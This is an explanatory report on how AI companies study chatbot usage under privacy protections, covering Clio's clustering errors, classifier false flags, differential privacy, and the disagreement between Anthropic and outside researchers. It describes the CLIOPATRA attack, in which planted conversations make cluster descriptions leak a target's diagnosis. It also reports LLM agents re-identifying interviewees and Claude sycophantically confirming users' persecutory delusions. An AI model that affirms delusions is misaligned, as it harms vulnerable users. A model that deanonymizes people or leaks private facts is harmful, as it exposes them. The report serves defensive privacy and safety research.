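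The August 2026 guidance describes several ways clusters can mislead. The most serious for safety research is the use of questions that force an answer. If researchers use a facet to ask what the assistant did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one. For Dana's conversation, it might write that the assistant failed to ask about other medicines. A few hundred such answers could form a cluster called "Gave medical guidance without adequate assessment", even though most of the conversations were fine. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the University of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. It advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to filter the sample with a separate classifier before clustering.

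Descriptions also tend to make conversations sound worse than they are. Clio's prompts instruct the model to describe harmful behaviour specifically, and state that clusters which clearly describe it are "slightly preferred". This helps the safety team find problems but produces more false alarms. Claude also tends to name an issue when asked for one, which makes the descriptions harsher still. In Anthropic's example, a description calls agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Separately, 3% of conversations don't fit their cluster, and a cluster's title may describe its worst conversations rather than its typical ones.

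Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, partly because the model words its summaries differently each time. If a cluster about medication grows from 400 conversations to 500 between two studies, the growth may not reflect any change in use. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so one title can cover unrelated activities. Each conversation goes into a single cluster, so when a conversation spans several topics, as roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations do, only one of them is counted.

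Anthropic says that researchers shouldn't cite Clio's published accuracy of 94% to support clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, because the original tests covered only topics. The figure is evidence that Clio can recognise a conversation about medicine, but not that it can measure how often Claude gives frightened people bad advice.

### Rare problems and false flags

A classifier can be right almost all the time and still badly overcount a rare problem. Whether it does depends on its specificity, the share of people or conversations without the problem that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, really show signs of suicidal planning in a week. A classifier with a recall of 90% would flag 1,350 of them.

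| | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| False flags | about 999 | 9,985 |
| Share of users flagged | 0.23% | 1.13% |
| Precision | 57% | 12% |

At 99% specificity, the raw figure is more than seven times the true one, because there are so many people without the problem that even a small error rate among them produces more false positives than there are real cases. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false positives because a stricter classifier would miss too many people at risk.

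A reader who knows recall and specificity can correct for this. Let p be the true prevalence and q the flagged share. The flagged cases are the real ones that the classifier catches plus the false alarms:

q = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With 99.9% specificity and the unrounded q of 0.235%, this is 0.00135 / 0.899, which returns the 0.15%.

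The corrected prevalence depends heavily on specificity. For the same flagged share, it would be 0.09% if the true specificity were 99.85% and 0.21% if it were 99.95%, so a difference of a tenth of a percentage point more than doubles the estimate. Recall matters much less, since any value from 80% to 95% gives a prevalence between 0.14% and 0.17%.

It's also very hard to measure specificity that accurately. If people labelled 3,000 conversations without the problem and found three false flags, the estimate would be 99.9%, but the true value could plausibly be from about 99.7% to 99.98%. Checking a random sample of the flagged cases takes less work and measures precision directly. The shortcut used above for "expressing" then works here too, since 0.235% × 57% / 90% is again about 0.15%.

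Recall is hard to measure because the missed cases are hard to find. In the example, 150 of them are scattered among nearly a million unflagged users, so reviewers would have to check more than 6,000 people to find one. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) had the same problem with a label for explicit bans on using AI. The random validation sample contained too few bans, so the researchers reviewed all 73 submissions that the classifier had flagged. They confirmed 61, a precision of 83.6%, but couldn't estimate recall. One way to estimate it is to check more of the cases that the classifier nearly flagged, then weight the results to match those cases' true share of traffic.

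If a classifier checks each message separately, users who send more messages are more likely to be falsely flagged. With a specificity of 99.9% per message and 26 messages a week, roughly the ChatGPT average, about 2.6% of users without the problem would get at least one false flag, assuming that the errors are independent. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users is a raw count, its classifiers must falsely flag a far smaller share of users than this, because the 0.15% includes any false flags. Even so, the count doesn't show what share of those users were flagged correctly.

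False flags also make safeguards look less effective than they are. If the true prevalence in the example fell by half, to 0.075%, the flagged share would fall by only 29%, from 0.23% to 0.17%, because the false flags would remain.

Readers can make the correction only if the developer publishes the flagged share, recall and specificity (or precision) for the same unit, with their margins of error. The developer also has to say how it chose the cases that people checked, and whether the headline figure is raw or already corrected. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement explains the trade-off between precision and recall but gives no values for either, so nobody outside the company can tell how far 0.15% is from the true share.

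### When a company's model grades its own replies

Claude labels conversations with Claude, and OpenAI's models label conversations with ChatGPT. This hardly matters for topic labels, which don't depend on the quality of the reply, but it matters more for labels that judge the reply. Two models from one company are likely to have similar training and so to miss similar problems. If that training rewarded a warm, agreeable tone, the model doing the labeling may well fail to flag replies that an outsider would call flattery.

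The errors don't all favour the company. When Claude classifies conversations, its tendency to report an issue makes Claude look worse than it is. The direction of the error can change with the question, so a developer has to measure it for each one.

When Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio with Anthropic's enforcement classifiers, they treated Claude's 1-to-5 safety ratings as correct. The ratings and the classifiers' flags had a correlation of 0.71 across clusters, but a comparison like this can't find harmful requests that both systems miss.

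Kappa doesn't reveal bias either, since it treats errors in both directions alike. A table showing how often the model confuses each pair of labels, and in which direction, is more informative. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's check, for instance, the work-use classifier's most common error was labeling personal conversations as work.

A more direct test would be to collect replies to the same user messages from several companies' models, hide which model wrote each reply, and have both people and the company's grader rate them. If Claude were the grader and rated Claude's replies more leniently than people did, but not ChatGPT's, that would be good evidence of bias. Another company's model could serve as a second grader, but models from different companies may share faults too, so people would still need to read some of the cases where the graders agree. Developers could run these tests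 on public or donated conversations without exposing private ones.

Replacing the grader can also create a false trend. Anthropic planned from the start to move Clio to its latest models, and a newer Claude may grade the same reply more strictly or more leniently. A company that reports a fall in sycophancy after such a change should also run the new grader on the old sample.

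## Protecting the people whose conversations are studied

Clio's summary of Dana's conversation about her mother's tablets left out the doctor and the town, but Anthropic still holds the full transcript. Most of the private information in it is about her mother, who may never have used Claude. People tell assistants about test results, custody disputes and suspicions about a spouse, and they often describe other people in more detail than themselves. Few of them are likely to know they are in a study. The companies explain how they drew their samples but don't mention telling people that their conversations were included.

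### What users have agreed to

Users accept research as part of the privacy policy. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* listed research among the company's "legitimate interests". European data protection law lets a company use people's data on this ground without asking for their consent, unless their interests outweigh the company's. Users may have a right to object, but they would have to know about the research to use it.

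The version of Anthropic's privacy policy in force since July 2026 is more explicit about research. According to a comparison with the January text by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Anthropic added research on topics such as the societal impacts of AI to its list of purposes. It also added that it may publish aggregated, de-identified or anonymised findings about how people use its services. Anthropic's summary, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, doesn't mention the new research purpose.

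The opt-out in the policy covers model training, not research. Companies sometimes apply the training setting to research as well. OpenAI, for example, excludes people who opted out of training from Signals. In its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic limited the sample from Claude Code, its programming tool, to users who had opted in to model improvement. It mentions no such limit for the pilot's two Claude.ai samples.

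There is a reasonable case for asking permission separately. Dana wrote to Claude for advice, and using her conversation in a published study of what people ask about medicines serves a different purpose, even if nobody can identify her in it. She might also feel differently about outside researchers than about Anthropic. Anthropic already asks for more specific permission when it interviews users. For sessions since March 2026, it may publish a person's de-identified answers only in line with the choices they made during the session. It may also combine the answers with summaries of how that person uses Claude.

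The main argument against separate consent is that it could bias the study. Suppose 1% of users have had a conversation about a crisis, and 20% of them agree to take part, compared with 50% of everyone else. Only about 0.4% of participants would have had such a conversation, and a company might decide that the problem was too small to act on. An opt-out would probably bias the results less than an opt-in, because most people leave settings alone. But it would also protect fewer of the people who would have refused if asked, and neither approach would give Dana's mother a say.

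How much consent matters depends partly on how well the protections work. If the published results can't reveal anything about an individual, the only remaining objection is to being studied without being asked. Some people will feel that strongly, but the case for asking is much stronger if the results can reveal someone's diagnosis.

### Filtering in layers

Clio applies several imperfect filters in sequence: the instructions to the summarising model, the minimum cluster sizes and the automated audit. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a notice to users, adds that employees cannot access raw conversations in research runs. In the safety team's runs, which skip some of these filters, only a few authorised staff can see the results. In the 2026 pilot, staff also read every cluster title and description before outsiders received them.

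Layered filters work well if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three filters misses one leak in ten. If the misses are independent, one leak in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same leaks are hard for every filter to catch, it could be close to one in ten. An age, a symptom and a diagnosis contain no name or address, so a model looking for names and addresses may well let them through at each stage.

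Minimum group sizes don't fully protect privacy. They count accounts, and one person can open several. They also don't protect a secret that everyone in a group shares, because anyone who knows that a person is in the group then knows the secret too. Readers can sometimes work out a number that the company withheld. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining conversation must be "high". The company counts this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person.

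It is hard to say how much these measures together protect people, because that depends on how well particular models follow particular instructions, which can change when the company switches models.

### Differential privacy

Google researchers Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a system like Clio with a privacy guarantee designed to hold however badly the language model behaves. The system uses differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data, or here one conversation, can change a published result.

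The definition compares two collections of conversations, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra conversation, say Dana's. M is the whole analysis, including some deliberate randomness, and E is any set of results that it might publish. The analysis is differentially private if, for every such pair and every E:

Pr[M(x) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which adding or removing Dana's conversation can change the probability of any result. The smaller epsilon is, the less the results can depend on her conversation. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions to epsilon's limit, and δ = 0 allows none.

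Suppose Dana's neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that her conversation is in the data, and then reads everything the company publishes. If δ = 0, epsilon limits how sure the neighbour can reasonably become that it is.

| Epsilon | Largest factor (e^ε) | A 10% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 10.4% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% |
| 25 | 72 billion | practically 100% |

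These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn much less. But an epsilon of 25 guarantees almost no privacy, so the label "differentially private" means little unless the company states its epsilon.

To meet the definition, Urania adds random noise at several points. It forms the clusters with a noisy version of k-means, then adds noise to their sizes and skips those that look too small. For each sampled conversation, a language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts, and passes only the most frequent ones to a model that writes the description. That model never receives a conversation or a summary of one, so it can't repeat a detail from Dana's.

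The guarantee also holds whatever else is in the data, including conversations someone planted to expose her. It doesn't cover the transcripts the company stores, which a thief or a curious employee could still read.

### The Gemini image study

Tucker-Ray and colleagues used Urania for their November 2026 study of image-making with Gemini. The study sorts 2.1 million conversations from 90 days in early 2026 into roughly 800 clusters and rates them on 21 yes-or-no features, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting. The published statistics have a total epsilon of at most 0.04, with δ = 0. Since e^0.04 is about 1.04, including or leaving out any one conversation changes the probability of any published result by at most about 4%, so a 50% chance would stay between about 48% and 52%.

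An epsilon of 0.04 is a very strict limit for so much detail. Protecting a single count at that level usually means adding noise with a standard deviation of about 35, which hardly matters for a count of 100,000 but would obscure a count of 50. Google could add less noise because it drew a random sample, and a conversation that is probably not in the sample has little influence on the result. If each conversation had a 1% chance of selection (an invented figure, because the real one is not in the study's privacy accounting), an epsilon of about 1.6 within the sample would come to about 0.04 overall. This works only if nobody finds out which conversations were in the sample.

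The 4% limit applies to one conversation, not to one person. For someone who had 25 of these conversations in the 90 days, the limits add up to 25 × 0.04 = 1, so their data as a whole could change a probability by a factor of up to e¹, or about 2.7. This means the heaviest users get the weakest protection. Liu and colleagues list guaranteeing protection for all of a user's data as an open problem. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later system from Google, still guarantees protection only for single documents.

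### What the noise and the keywords cost

Keywords don't show how the things they name are related. From "medication", "dizziness" and "elderly", a model could write a fair description of people discussing side effects. But unless another keyword covered it, the description would miss that these people wanted to stop taking their tablets, which a safety team would need to know.

The noise removes uncommon topics. At the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, the noise in each keyword count has a standard deviation of about seven. A keyword that appears in 60 of a cluster's conversations will almost certainly be kept despite this noise, but one that appears in three is hard to distinguish from one that appears in none.

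The researchers ran Urania on a public collection of chats and measured what share of the topics from a non-private analysis it also found. Coverage fell from 72% at the loosest privacy setting to 8% at the strictest, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The first small step towards more privacy cut coverage to 46%, although it removed only 11% of the clusters. The researchers suspect that the noisy clustering systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. Even the strictest setting isn't very strict, since the epsilons of its parts add up to about 5.

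Language models that compared the two sets of summaries preferred the private ones in 62–70% of cases, but both sets scored poorly, averaging below 1.4 out of 5 when a model rated them separately.

CALLIOPE, whose developers include several of Urania's, tries to avoid the sudden loss of topics. It has a language model propose topics directly from noisy keyword counts, without embeddings or k-means. When its developers, Cohen and colleagues, tested both systems at epsilons of 0.1, 1 and 10, Urania's results deteriorated quickly at the stricter settings, while CALLIOPE's topics mainly became fewer and broader. CALLIOPE also costs more to run, about $175 compared with $40 on their largest dataset. They tested it on banking queries, film reviews, news articles and other short texts, so its performance on long, wandering conversations with an assistant is less certain. If the noise removes every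 keyword, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, so the list could look sensible but contain nothing from the data.

In the image study, Tucker-Ray and colleagues say that the noise prevents precise comparisons of the language in different categories of prompt. They call their results "directional", partly because nobody could check the classifications against the conversations. In their ranking of countries by how often users specify the position of objects, the countries from fourth to tenth place are within 0.9 percentage points of each other, so their order probably means very little. That is tolerable in a study of image styles, but a company would need much better precision to know whether a safeguard had reduced a problem from 0.15% of users to 0.10%.

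### An attack on a copy of Clio

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested what a determined attacker could extract from layered filters. Kairouz works at Google Research and also co-wrote *Urania*, so the team isn't neutral between the two approaches, but its results are specific enough for others to check.

The researchers built a local copy of Clio from its published prompts and ran it on 1,000 public chats. They added invented medical conversations to these chats, one at a time, each containing a person's age, gender, symptoms and disease. Their attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. The attacker could plant conversations in the data and read the published cluster descriptions, but could never see the person's conversation. The attacker intended the planted conversations to join that conversation's cluster and make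 the cluster description reveal the disease.

The researchers repeated this for 100 targets, with four families of models running the copy. As a baseline, Claude guessed the disease from the age, gender and symptom alone, without seeing any clusters, and was right 22% of the time.

| Models running the copy | Correct when the attacker always answers | Targets with a confident answer | Confident answers that were correct |
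|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The 34% for Claude overstates how much the clusters revealed, because the attacker used the baseline guess whenever the clusters contained nothing useful. A better measure is the 17% of targets for whom the attacker learned the disease and could be sure of it. The study's best-known figure, 65%, comes from Qwen, but Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude.

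The automated audit flagged none of 163 clusters from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them its top privacy rating. The researchers ran this test separately, having left the audit out of the main attack. The audit's explanations included statements that the descriptions contained no names or locations and that age and gender are common details.

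The attacker already knows who the man is and is missing only the diagnosis, so a description of an unnamed man with lung cancer can reveal it, although one could defend the audit on the grounds that the description identifies nobody. Annamalai and colleagues point out that Clio's original paper claims to protect information of this kind. They also tried the attack on a more specific kind of secret, the access keys that programmers use for online services, and extracted 56 out of 100. In those test chats, however, the invented user had asked Claude to reproduce the key exactly, which made the attack easier.

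The attack became much less effective as the dataset grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets for whom the attacker got a confident answer fell from 26% at 1,000 chats to 8% at 10,000 and 2% at 100,000. Both confident answers at 100,000 chats were correct, but two cases are too few to show that such answers are always right. Anthropic's published studies have used 250,000 to several million conversations, and nobody has published a test of the attack at that scale.

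Urania resisted the attack better, even at settings far too loose to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. At an epsilon of 25, the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description, so only 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, depending on the model. At an epsilon of 50, the attacker was right every time with Qwen and 58% to 71% of the time with the other models.

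Annamalai and colleagues think similar attacks could work against OpenAI's and Google's systems, but didn't try any. OpenAI's system looks harder to attack this way because its fixed categories leave no free text where a diagnosis could appear, and the company publishes only results that combine at least 100 users.

### Anthropic's reply and the Imperial College audit

The researchers reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was and described some defences that it was exploring. In August 2026, Anthropic published a threat model, a document that sets out which attackers a system should withstand and what would count as a breach. It counts four outcomes as harms:

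- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed with it
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about the members of a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation
- linking an organisation to something it hasn't made public

The attacker in the threat model is a competent outsider who works from published material, knows how Clio works, and can use the open web and the most capable AI models. Anthropic gave the threat model and the clusters from its pilot to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more, to try to identify someone or cause any of the other harms.

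It identified nobody, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach, since the project has many unrelated users. The company still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to change how Clio writes descriptions.

Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant them or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a large enough cluster and pass both automated and human review.

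Sampling is the best of these arguments. Suppose people have 50 million conversations with Claude during the study's dates (an invented figure) and Anthropic samples 250,000 of them, or 0.5%. The attacker would have to plant about 10,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample. More importantly, the target's own conversation would be missing from the sample 199 times out of 200, however many the attacker planted. Even if the attack worked on 2% of the targets in the sample, as it did at 100,000 chats, the chance of success against a chosen person would be about 1 in 10,000.

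Annamalai and colleagues reply that neither the audit nor the threat model rules out their attacker. Once outsiders can propose studies and the clusters become public, a researcher or someone they know could have the motive and knowledge to plant conversations. They also argue that planting very large numbers of conversations is plausible, because Anthropic itself reports that malicious actors run automated accounts at scale.

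They are right about the audit, which gave the lab finished clusters and no chance to influence them. Their objection to the threat model is slightly unfair, because Anthropic does discuss planted conversations and, separately, a malicious researcher. But it doesn't consider a malicious researcher who also plants conversations. That person would know the study's question and might guess its dates, especially if the study compares usage before and after a model release, as one in the pilot did. This weakens Anthropic's argument about timing but not its argument about sampling.

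The two sides have mostly tested different things. The Imperial College audit is decent evidence that a capable reader can't identify people from the clusters Anthropic released, at least within two weeks. CLIOPATRA is good evidence that Clio's filters can all fail together, and that Clio's automated audit shouldn't count as much of a safeguard. It doesn't show how often the filters would fail together on the live system, where the target's conversations may not be in the sample and staff read the descriptions before release. Anthropic could find out by letting an outside team use test accounts to put invented secrets into ordinary traffic, plant conversations around them, and check whether any secret appeared in a cluster.

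### Re-identifying people in published interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, whom the interviewer had asked to describe a recent research project. In 24 of these, the scientist mentioned published work. Li then used a language model with web search to look for publications that matched the descriptions. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

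The model matched seven interviews to publications with high confidence, and Li confirmed six of the matches by hand. Some of the matches were theses, which identify the scientist because they have a single author. The others narrowed the scientist's identity to a paper's authors. Several participants had criticised colleagues, admitted lacking technical confidence or described uses of AI that an employer or a journal might not allow.

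Li contacted Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by early January 2026. However, the script for the general workforce interviews had included the assurance that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which a participant could easily have taken as a promise of anonymity.

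In a follow-up paper, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) covered all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up under repeated checks. The true number is uncertain because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants. The researchers also ran a test with known answers, in which a model wrote 822 interviews based on real people who had held question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. The best models named the right person in almost half of them. The researchers then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the transcripts that models had identified, and at least one model could still identify the person in 85% of them. People with so much about themselves online are easier to find than most, so these rates don't apply to ordinary users.

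This shows that removing names is weak protection for a full conversation, and that a company can't solve the problem of outside access by publishing redacted chats. The risk also grows after a transcript is published. A scientist whose paper was still under review in December 2025 may become identifiable when the paper appears, and by then other people will have copies of the transcript. None of this is evidence against Clio's clusters, which contain no transcripts.

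### Checking results that nobody can read

Strong privacy protections also make mistakes harder to find. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), badly worded questions, like the one Anthropic suspected in Oxford's study, are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions over several weeks. The outside teams tested theirs on WildChat, where they could read the chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when used on conversations with Claude.

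Differential privacy makes checking harder still. Cohen and colleagues point out that even a score for how well the clusters fit the data depends on the private conversations, so publishing it without adding more noise would break the privacy guarantee. A team that reports its error rate has to use part of its epsilon to do so, which leaves less for the findings.

If a company will use a study's results to decide how its assistant responds to suicidal users, there is a good argument for letting a few trained people read a small random sample of the conversations under strict controls. The company could instead ask a few hundred randomly chosen users for permission to read one conversation each. That would respect their wishes, but people with the most sensitive conversations would probably refuse most often, and a classifier's mistakes matter most in those conversations.

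## Deciding which findings call for a safeguard

A single usage study can turn up hundreds of worrying patterns, far more than a company can build protections against. The most common ones are often the mildest, so frequency alone is a poor basis for deciding which to address first.

Anthropic sorts possible harms from Claude into physical, psychological, economic, and societal harms, and harms to a person's autonomy. According to Enterprise AI World, a trade publication, the company also weighs how likely and widespread a harm is, whom it affects, how long it lasts, how much the technology contributes, and whether a remedy is feasible. Anthropic calls this a lens and not a formal grading system, so outsiders have no score to check.

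### From a percentage to a priority

Most of these considerations fit into a rough formula:

harm prevented = conversations × prevalence × (h₁ − h₀) × r

Here h₁ is the chance that someone is harmed after a bad reply, and h₀ is the chance that the same person would have been harmed after a good one. The difference between them is the assistant's contribution to the risk. The last term, r, is the share of bad replies that a safeguard would turn into good ones.

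Suppose an assistant has 10 million conversations a week, and in 0.01% of them, or 1,000, it wrongly tells someone that they can stop taking a prescribed medicine. If 5% of these people come to harm, compared with 3% after a good reply, the bad replies cause 20 extra cases of harm a week, and a safeguard that fixes half of these replies prevents 10. Suppose the assistant also praises a poem too warmly in 2% of conversations, or 200,000 a week. This barely raises the chance of any harm worth preventing, so it may need no remedy.

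The formula counts cases of one kind of harm but leaves out severity, so someone still has to decide how many broken friendships matter as much as one hospital admission. It also leaves out the burden a safeguard places on people who don't need it. For example, a warning on every question about medicine would reach a great many people besides the 1,000 who need it.

A low rate isn't enough reason to dismiss a problem. Sharma and colleagues point out that a problem in 0.076% of conversations would occur about 76,000 times a day on a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. But nearly every problem would occur thousands of times a day at that volume, so a high count isn't enough to justify a safeguard either.

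### When someone has broken a rule

The decision is easiest when a finding shows people breaking the company's rules. Anthropic doesn't have to estimate h₁ or h₀ for behaviour its usage policy already forbids, and it can close the accounts. The search-engine spam network was one such case, and Tamkin and colleagues describe two more. In one, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit roleplay. In the other, several accounts with heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude without permission. Some of these schemes would have evaded a search for matching text, but Clio could detect them because it groups conversations by meaning.

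A suspicious cluster only starts an investigation, in which a few authorised staff read the flagged conversations. Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automated action based on a cluster alone. This protects people whose conversations were put in the wrong cluster. The company doesn't usually ban someone for one explicit conversation, and it removed the roleplay accounts because they were coordinated.

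A company may find milder misuse than it was looking for. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic was concerned about sophisticated disinformation and the impersonation of officials. But most of the election activity it removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy also prohibits.

When Anthropic compared Clio's ratings with its existing filters, it also found concerning clusters in which the filters left many conversations unflagged. The filters flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes. The other 69% of the roleplay conversations weren't necessarily all failures, since some may have been within the rules and Claude may have refused the request in others.

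The filters also flagged too many harmless conversations, including some about choosing a profile picture. The right response to a finding like that is to loosen a safeguard.

### The disempowerment study

Most worrying conversations about personal matters break no rule, so the company has to judge the harm itself. Sharma and colleagues attempted this in the disempowerment study, which they presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They took 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and looked for three kinds of distortion:

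- **Reality distortion:** Claude could lead the user to believe something false, for example by agreeing that a neighbour is spying on them through the television.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to Claude, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by having Claude script every message to a romantic interest.

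The researchers mainly rated the *potential* for each distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they went on to do. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, mild includes leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected, moderate includes validating a questionable belief, and severe includes confirming a delusion.

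Opus also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. The table combines figures from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

| Share of conversations | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
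| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | about 1 in 300 |

Mild action distortion is more than 100 times as common as the severe kind, but it includes people who ask "should I send this now?" and then decide for themselves. People ask friends the same question, and it's hard to see what a safeguard would improve.

About 1,100 conversations in the sample involved severe reality distortion. In some clusters, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that a network of relatives, colleagues and government agencies was persecuting them, or that they were prophets. Across moderate and severe cases, the researchers found that Claude agreed with a false belief the user had brought far more often than it invented one, and the user then came back with a more elaborate version. Training Claude to make fewer factual errors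 would therefore leave most of these conversations unchanged.

The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development. A safeguard for one of the riskier topics would not affect most of Claude's conversations, and Anthropic later chose to work on relationship advice.

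Severe vulnerability was about four times as common as severe reality distortion, but it is much less clear how far Claude contributed to it. Many of these people were dealing with bereavement, abuse or financial collapse. Sharma and colleagues argue that immediate safety should come before autonomy when someone is in an acute crisis, which suggests referring them to a crisis line. But one cluster consisted of suicidal people who refused, often angrily, every crisis line and human contact Claude suggested. In another, users kept asking for reassurance even though Claude often told them they were seeking it compulsively. These responses had already failed, so r may be close to zero for a safeguard that only adds more of them.

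The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. Users said things like "you've opened my eyes", and some appeared to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. Signs of action distortion appeared in 0.018%, or about 270. Typically, someone had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. They found no cases of actual value judgement distortion in this sample.

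### How reliable the severity ratings are

To test Opus, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales (three distortions and four amplifying factors). Opus matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. Sharma and colleagues call this high agreement.

Coming within one level is a weak standard on a four-level scale. A rater that picked levels at random would meet it 50–75% of the time, depending on the mix of labels. A rater that called every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones, which are rare enough in ordinary traffic that it would score above 99% without detecting anything.

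The 0.076% figure depends on how well Opus separates moderate cases from severe ones, but agreement within one level counts a rating as correct even when it confuses the two. Suppose the true rates of reality distortion were 0.04% severe and 0.45% moderate, and Opus wrongly rated 8% of the moderate cases as severe. It would report 0.076% severe and about 0.41% moderate, almost exactly what the study found. Every rating could be within one level of the truth, yet the true rate of severe cases would be about half the published one. Opus could just as easily rate severe cases as moderate, which would make the published rate too low.

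The test conversations were all in English and came from users who had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers deliberately included many that an earlier classifier had rated severe, so the test shows little about false alarms among ordinary conversations. Only one person labelled the conversations, so the test also can't show whether people would agree about what is severe.

The results for authority may be unreliable. Severe cases (about 1 in 3,900) were more than twice as common as moderate ones (1 in 8,500), which is odd for a graded scale. Some flagged conversations also had the roles reversed, with users requiring Claude to call *them* "Master".

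The screening step lowers the figures slightly. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, it removed about 12% of those rated moderate or severe on any scale. That share may be different in the live sample, where the step removed 93% of all conversations, compared with 78% in the test.

The evidence for the actual-harm figures is weaker. The researchers adjusted the model's instructions until its labels matched theirs on a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious mistakes while they searched for those examples. This is somewhat reassuring, but the 720 conversations with signs of actual reality distortion are only a tenth of the 7,200 or so with moderate or severe potential for it, so misclassifying one in ten of those could have produced the whole figure.

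Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The study is decent evidence that these patterns exist and are much more common in personal conversations, but its rates would be a poor baseline for judging whether a safeguard had cut severe cases by a third.

### Why users preferred the riskier conversations

The researchers ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

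Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, often with regret. They were also below average for actual value judgement distortion, but the researchers had found no genuine examples to check that classifier against. People who had taken on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, because someone who believes his colleagues are plotting against him, for example, has no reason to complain when the assistant agrees.

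These ratings can't show how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. But the pattern held in every topic area, so it doesn't arise simply because people rate conversations about relationships higher than those about code.

This is a serious problem for a company that tunes its safeguards to user approval. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude to question the man's story about his colleagues, then compared ratings before and after. The share of thumbs up might well fall, and a team that used approval as its test would then remove a safeguard that was working. The team would do better to have clinicians judge the replies, or to ask users again a few weeks later.

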